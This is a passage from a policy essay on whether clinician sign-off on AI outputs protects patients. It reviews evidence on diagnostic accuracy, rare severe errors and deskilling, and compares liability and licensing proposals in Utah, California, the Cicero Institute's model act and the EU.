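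There is little evidence specifically on clinicians using language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only two eligible studies that compared diagnostic or interpretive accuracy with and without AI. Their pooled result is compatible with AI making clinicians either far more accurate or far less accurate.

Adding a clinician to the AI does help on some medical tasks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals judged the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of physician-revised AI drafts scored 4 or more, compared with 64.6% of texts by physicians alone and 53.3% of texts by AI alone. This task is closer to sign-off than the diagnosis trials, because the physicians started from a draft.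 But the study used invented scenarios and measured ratings, so it doesn't show how many errors the physicians caught.

AI is also still worse than doctors at some kinds of record-keeping. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Physicians' records averaged 1.38 errors and GPT-5.1's averaged 2.31, mostly because the AI left out more. Vaccaro's evidence suggests that AI plus a clinician should do well on this kind of task. The case for human review is therefore stronger for some notes than for a diagnosis from a complete written case.

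### What the clinician learns from the patient

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, keeping a human in the loop to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They partly blame algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI, according to Medical Economics.

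Emergency rooms are among the few places where researchers have compared doctors and AI on real patients. A study in *Science* compared second opinions from an AI and from physicians on randomly selected emergency patients at a large hospital, and the AI outperformed the physicians, according to the abstract that MedicalBrief reproduces. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop." He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room, and he may be right about what patients want.

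Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out that the AI worked from text alone, while a doctor also has to notice how a patient looks and sounds. In a written test case, a clinician has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts matter, so "AI alone" depends on that earlier work. Goh and colleagues gave this as a reason not to treat their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reviews more recent comparisons and finds that most still rely on simulated cases, so they don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

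There is some evidence that AI's lead shrinks as tasks become more realistic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review by Chen and colleagues in which language models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and won less often when tasks were more realistic and clinicians more experienced. Many of the models reviewed are probably old by now, but their age alone would not explain why realism made a difference.

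Google's AMIE is a system that interviews patients by text. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated its history-taking favorably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic and found that its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors', rather than better, although AMIE had no access to medical records.

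This objection to AI-only care is a good reason to involve a clinician who has examined the patient, but not a clinician who, like the reviewers in Utah's prescription pilot, has read only the text the AI read.

### Rare, severe errors

An AI can have an excellent average score and still occasionally make a fatal mistake. An error that occurs once in 1,000 patients has almost no chance of appearing in a trial with six cases, like Goh's.

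Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians for severe errors. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a recommendation or omission that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Strict grading may have inflated the AI figures, which come from selected cases and don't measure harm to actual patients. But even a system with the lowest error rate, about one case in 35, clearly needs some kind of check.

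More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which reviewers find hardest to notice, so a clinician's signature isn't necessarily a good check. To support sign-off, researchers would have to show that reviewers fix more severe errors than they introduce. Wu's trial can't settle this because its physicians could use AI while writing their plans but didn't review finished AI plans.

A second AI might catch some of these errors more cheaply. Wu and colleagues had models revise their own answers or each other's, and teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing itself. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. But a second AI can't supply information missing from the record.

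### Different errors

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result if they know the answer in some of the cases the AI gets wrong. In the dermatology experiment, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong in 48 of the 736 decisions. A reviewer who always knew which of the two answers to trust would have been right 94.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the AI alone.

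The physicians reached 82.6%. They had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they couldn't reliably tell when to use it. They gave up some of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and they rejected its correct advice in more than a third of the cases where they had started out wrong.

In Wu's trial, physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 alone, if they had kept everything they wrote and added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them. Combining two lists of actions fills gaps in each without requiring anyone to judge which list is better. A hospital could try this by having the clinician write a plan before seeing the AI's, then having software show what each plan left out. This would not work for a single diagnosis or a drug dose, where someone has to choose one answer.

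The evidence therefore supports the claim that clinicians and AI make different errors, but much less of it shows that an approval step makes use of that difference.

### Skill loss

Clinicians who can catch an AI's errors today may get worse at it if the AI does most of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Their clinics had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in total.

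The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study had a before-and-after design and no comparison clinics, so it couldn't rule out other causes, such as heavier workloads or patients with fewer adenomas to find.

A newer study found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The figures show how often they found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

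| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the Norwegian data narrowly exclude a loss that large, though the two studies counted different growths.

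AI had not improved the experienced Norwegians' detection, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but their result is less certain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. AI that marks polyps may teach beginners what to look for, whereas AI that gives a finished diagnosis might let them skip the reasoning.

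None of these studies measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. If the catch rate fell by a fifth, as adenoma detection did in Poland, reviewers who used to catch 60% of errors would catch about 48%. They would miss about six more errors per 1,000 outputs from a tool that makes 50, but less than one more from a tool that makes five, so lost skill does less damage to review as the AI improves. Lost skill would matter much more when the same clinicians had to work without the AI.

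## How accountability rules could treat more capable AI

Most sign-off rules assume that a clinician can read each output before it takes effect and knows enough to judge it. Both assumptions get weaker as AI systems do more. US state legislators are already trying alternatives. They introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

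The proposals differ in what they require and who is accountable for harm. The table compares five of them, including *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law that the Cicero Institute, a policy group, wrote for state legislatures to adopt.

| Rule | Main demand | Who answers for harm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's draft on clinical AI | Strictly defined review of each output | Clinicians, for errors they could reasonably have caught; for systems that act first, whoever controls them | Draft for the 2027 session |
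| California's AB 1979 | Health facilities must protect clinicians' independent judgment | Existing liability rules still apply | Signed into law |
| Cicero Institute's model act | A state license for companies whose AI matches human performance | The licensed company | Bills in Idaho and Iowa did not pass |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Products that a competent person can oversee | Other laws decide | Does not yet apply to medical devices |
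| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Mainly the manufacturer | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Utah's definition of review

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and state representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft legislation that sorts clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems, as Nonalgorithmic describes them, draft notes or suggest diagnoses and leave every clinical action to a licensed provider. Directive systems follow an approved protocol and act before a provider looks at the case. Integrated autonomous systems can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

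A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the output for the individual patient before it reaches them and is free to change or reject it. The draft also lists five practices that don't count, most of which resemble existing or proposed arrangements.

| Practice that does not count | A similar arrangement |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of outputs | Phase three of Doctronic's prescription pilot |
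| Checking after the output has reached the patient | Phase two of the same pilot |
| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | Checking that every field in an AI note has something in it |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | "Supervised" AI in the Cicero Institute's model act |
| Review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | Cigna's batch denials, as the patients suing the company describe them |

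If the draft's definition makes a system autonomous when its output gets no meaningful review, a hospital whose doctors sign AI diagnoses unread may be running an autonomous system without knowing it. Under the draft, directive and autonomous systems may operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which subjects the company to regular audits. Signing without review would therefore no longer keep a product in the least regulated class. But the state would have to find out how doctors use their sign-off screens, which it can't learn from a log of signatures.

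Someone will also have to decide how many outputs are too many to review. The federal rule on cervical slides sets a numerical limit for laboratories, whereas Utah's test would leave hospitals to argue about the limit after an injury.

Under the draft, the law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The hospital and the developer would get no such protection, including for how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

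This would help a doctor who signed a plausible risk score from a model that underestimates risk in a whole group of patients, but it would do little for one who signed a note listing a blood thinner after the patient had said she no longer took it. Cases between these two are harder. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, 15 of 20 physicians failed to flag a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. A defense lawyer could cite that result as proof that the error was hard to detect, and the family's lawyer could answer that the textbook signs were in the message. If courts treated any error that most doctors miss as undetectable, doctors could defend a careless mistake by showing that it was common.

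When a system acts before a clinician reviews the case, the draft treats whoever controls it as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to deploy, configure or disable the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital that configures a system might also count as a controller.

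The draft could still leave a liability gap for patients harmed by assistive systems. If an error was undetectable, the presumption protects the doctor, and the provider-style liability doesn't apply because the system did not act first. The patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless or the software defective, which is hard for the same reasons that developers are already difficult to sue. On its *Policy Work* page, which predates the draft, the office states its aim as placing responsibility "where the real decision was made". The draft protects a doctor who signs a note containing an undetectable error, but it is less clear about who is responsible instead.

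### California and the right to disagree

A reviewer with enough time and information may still hesitate to reject an output if they could lose their job for it. California's legislature tried to address this in 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law a general duty to protect clinicians' judgment but vetoed the more specific protections for clinicians who disagree with software.

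The law he signed, AB 1979, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgment when decision support informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The April version of the bill went further and would have required facilities to "ensure" that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *AB 1979* (2026). A hospital can take reasonable steps, such as adopting a policy and training its staff, even if its doctors keep signing drafts they haven't read.

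AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision support. Newsom objected that the bill would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. The objection has merit, because a hospital should be able to discipline a doctor who keeps dismissing correct warnings, and someone has to tell that doctor apart from one who rejects bad advice. But legislators could assign that decision to a medical board or an independent panel.

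The bill would also have limited another party's ability to defend itself by arguing that the clinician was at fault for not overriding the AI. Newsom's veto message doesn't discuss this provision, so his view of it is unknown.

Newsom vetoed a third bill, SB 903, on the same day. It would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. He thought its restrictions were too broad because a professional would have to directly approve routine screening determinations. His objection makes sense if a tool is rarely wrong and the next step is only a conversation with a clinician, because approving each result takes time the clinician could spend with patients who need help.

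Utah's draft would bar hospitals from requiring anyone to use an AI tool as a condition of employment, so a doctor could decline to use one. The draft wouldn't necessarily protect a doctor who uses such a tool every day but rejects its advice more often than the manager would like.

California also enacted SB 503, which requires developers and the organizations that deploy AI to identify, document and reduce specified risks of biased impact. Deployers must also monitor on an ongoing basis, which is likely to be more effective than an additional human sign-off at catching faults that show up only across hundreds of patients.

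### Licensing the AI or its maker

The Cicero Institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, wants to license the company that runs the AI as a health care provider. It first argues that delaying AI also does harm, because rural hospitals are closing and patients face dangerous waits for care. The details below are from version 2.0 of its model act, published in August 2026; the institute posted version 2.1 in September.

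Companies would need a license for any fully autonomous service. They would usually start with a two-year provisional license, during which the state could limit how many patients the AI treats or require physicians to review a set number of cases. For a full license, the AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. The company would then report the AI's performance every year, and the state could suspend the license if safety declined.

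The act makes clear whom a patient can sue. When a licensed AI service treats someone who reasonably relies on it, the company owes that person a professional duty and must carry malpractice insurance. The patient could argue that the care was worse than a reasonable clinician would have given, without first proving that the software was defective. For autonomous care, this is much better than a license agreement that leaves every decision to a doctor who never saw the case.

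Other provisions weaken that accountability. The act caps damages for pain and other non-economic harm during the provisional period if the company has substantially complied with the rules, except in cases such as gross negligence. Companies must keep a record of each version of their decision logic for two years so that auditors can reconstruct what happened. But the requirement doesn't cover parts the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which may have made the decision. Two years may also be too short, since the act requires insurance that lasts a year beyond the deadline for malpractice claims.

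The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if it needed an extended ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional license after swearing that it met the requirements. In version 2.0, this license lasts up to 90 days. A new rule that materially restricted AI providers would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board. The board would have four licensed health professionals, one public representative, and four experts in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety, so the four experts could block a restriction that every other member supported.

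Requiring the AI to match a prudent human is a sensible starting point, but the requirement will become less demanding as AI improves. If the best systems made half as many errors as doctors, the act would still license one that was only as good as a doctor. An average can also hide rare, severe errors. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a *Newsweek* event whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm. Tanner quotes him as saying, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

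The act still gives a regulatory advantage to software that keeps a human in the loop. Software that only advises a clinician usually needs no license if the clinician keeps independent authority over the decision. Tools that help with documentation are also exempt if they don't materially influence care. Like the FDA's criterion, the exemption for advisory software depends on the clinician's role, not on how many errors clinicians catch.

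The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician. In June 2026, its delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. A resolution submitted for that meeting asked the AMA to write model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". In November, the AMA ran the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

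Yet the AMA leaves room for some kinds of authorization. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a framework the AMA published in October for AI that takes over clinical functions. The framework's principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". A footnote explains that licensure here means permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

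The AMA and the Cicero Institute would both require evidence of how well AI performs. They disagree mainly about whether the state should license a function or a provider, and about who should be responsible for the result. The AMA would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. The Cicero Institute would make the company responsible, and the physician who serves as its medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's outputs.

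### Competent oversight and defective products in Europe

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

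These duties bind developers and hospitals, and they resemble the conditions for meaningful review that van de Sande and colleagues proposed. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. It requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. However, wrong output misled the Australian students even though they knew their software made mistakes, and it misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a course on AI.

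The article is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There is no equivalent rule for a diagnosis, and the nurses in Sydney showed how easily people who are supposed to check separately end up checking together.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Hospitals therefore have no results from Article 14 to learn from yet.

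The new Product Liability Directive takes effect much sooner. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Proving a defect in a complex model can still be very difficult, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

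The directive also limits how far a doctor's signature can protect the manufacturer. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the patient for the full harm, although national law may let it recover part of the cost from the other person. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract. A license term like the one in the Alabama case, which left final decisions to doctors, should therefore give a manufacturer less protection in Europe.

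Manufacturers may still argue that a product wasn't defective because its instructions told clinicians to check every output. Patients can reply that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. Given the evidence on drug alerts and AI drafts, a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that hurried review was unforeseeable.

### What signers will be able to find out

Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, a US federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain this information before they use a tool.

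Probably few busy doctors read such disclosures before signing off on a score, so the change may have little immediate effect on how often they catch errors. It matters more to the hospital staff who choose tools and tell clinicians what to watch for. A hospital can't warn its doctors that a model works poorly in patients over 80 if it doesn't know this. The FDA's criterion for independent review still gives some developers a reason to explain their products, but hospitals would have less information to compare when choosing tools.

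A tool that shows less about its limits will leave more errors that a clinician could not reasonably have detected. If Utah enacts its presumption, such a tool would be legally safer for the doctor who signs. Utah's draft partly counters this by leaving the hospital exposed to claims over which tools it selected.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argues that legislators should stop assuming that human oversight works. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be free to disagree with the algorithm, and others call for meaningful human involvement.

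Green objects that people generally can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it, and can blame that official if something goes wrong.

He proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. In medicine, a hospital might have to show how many planted errors its doctors catch in AI-written notes before counting their signatures as a safeguard.

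Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid, whereas a patient may be able to choose another clinic. Medicine also already has licensing and malpractice law. Because clinics differ and vendors update their models often, evidence from one clinic or model version may not apply to another. Requiring a new study for every update could delay improvements that prevent harm. A regulator could reduce the delay by asking for large studies only of high-risk uses and accepting regular small samples for the rest.

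Utah's pilots come closest to this approach. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical AI tool ordinarily starts with a human reviewing each case in advance and moves to lighter monitoring only after it reaches a set rate of agreement with the reviewers. Outside evaluators will also run clinical and technical checks on new proposals. The office has also tightened Doctronic's terms, which now require 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total.

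Agreement is a weak test, however, because it doesn't show how good the reviewers are. Adding a few prescriptions with deliberate errors to each group of 250 would test that, provided the software stopped those prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports the Utah medical board's call to suspend the pilot, wants boards to require records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject an AI's output. It also wants records of the information the system used and what it recommended. The second set would be more valuable because an investigator could use it to judge whether the clinician was right, which isn't possible from a count of overrides.

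### Speed, volume and expertise

Reviewing each output becomes impractical long before AI becomes perfect. In the earlier example, a clinician who took long enough to catch 60% of hard-to-find errors could review about 105 drafts a day. A service that produced 10,000 drafts a day would need about 95 clinicians doing nothing else. If Utah enforced its definition, a company producing that many would have to hire those clinicians, produce fewer drafts, or apply to run its system as directive or autonomous. Many companies would probably apply, and the lack of review would then at least be officially recognized.

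For some treatments, nobody could approve each action in time. Automated insulin pumps already adjust a patient's dose every few minutes. A clinician decides whether the patient should have the pump and chooses the settings it works within. Utah's directive class extends the same idea to other systems by requiring an approved protocol. Setting limits in advance works best when the limits are easy to state and the system can recognize when a case falls outside them. It is harder for an AI that interviews patients and may not notice what they leave out.

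Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code, offer a limited comparison because many ask the user for permission before certain actions. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it reported that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

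Like an override rate, the 93% figure doesn't show how many of the requests deserved approval. The change with experience is more informative. Users seem to move from approving every step to watching for trouble. That can be sensible for a programmer, who can often undo a bad change and may quickly see that the code doesn't work. But a clinician can't take back a dose, may not learn of an error for months, and is risking somebody else's health. The figures suggest that approval will become routine in other settings too when requests are frequent, but a hospital can't use them to predict its catch rate.

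Lack of expertise is a separate problem, which more time won't solve. Suppose a family doctor in a rural clinic uses AI to plan treatment for a rare cancer. The doctor is licensed, has an hour to read the plan and may reject it, but probably can't tell whether one of the drugs is a mistake. The EU's requirement for competence addresses this more directly than a rule that accepts any licensed provider. Sending the plan to an oncologist would be better, but a shortage of oncologists may be why the clinic uses AI.

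Utah's presumption would gradually move liability away from clinicians in such cases without any change in the law. As AI improves, obvious errors should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones a reasonable signer couldn't have caught. Whether patients gain or lose from this depends on how easily they can recover damages from the developer or hospital instead. The EU directive gives them a way to do this, while Utah's draft does so mainly for systems that act first.

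### The case for keeping a human signature

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having. *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarizes the AMA's list of physicians' enduring responsibilities, which rests on trust, judgment and ethical conduct. Requiring a signature can give a patient someone who can refuse, explain and answer for the decision.

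The power to refuse protects patients from the AI's mistakes and from the people who run it. An insurer that wants to deny more claims, or a telehealth company that wants to approve more renewals, can change a setting and affect every later case. If licensed people must agree to each decision, the company has to persuade or pressure many of them, and some may object, as Debby Day did at Cigna. This is a strong argument for human approval where a company profits from one answer. The argument depends on protecting those who object, as California's vetoed bill would have done.

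A clinician who has considered a case can also explain the decision to the patient and respond to new facts. AI can explain it too, often more clearly, so the clinician's advantage is being able to change the decision and take responsibility for the change. A clinician who signed without reading, if asked about the decision later, can only read the record and construct a reason.

Accountability to the patient depends partly on sanctions. Nonalgorithmic points out that a board can examine a licensed physician, discipline them and ask them to explain a choice, whereas a company can only be fined or lose its license. Penalizing a company may still do more to prevent errors, since a company, unlike a disciplined doctor, can correct a fault for every patient at once. But a company can treat fines as a cost of business, whereas losing a license ends a doctor's career.

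All three arguments assume that the signer made a decision. In the second phase of Utah's prescription pilots, the AI may send a renewal straight to the pharmacist, but each renewal carries a physician's name, sometimes only because the physician set the protocol. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as keeping "an accountable practitioner behind every order". A physician who never saw the renewal could not have refused it and can't explain why that particular patient received it.

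A physician could explain the protocol: which medicines it covers, when the AI must refer a patient to a doctor, and what would make the physician suspend the service. A signature on the protocol would then record decisions the physician had made. For the signature to protect patients, the physician would need to see the results, have the power to stop the system without the company's permission, and answer for leaving it running after the results showed harm. The Cicero Institute's model act makes a medical director responsible for safety protocols and quality checks, but it doesn't expressly give the director the power to shut the service down.
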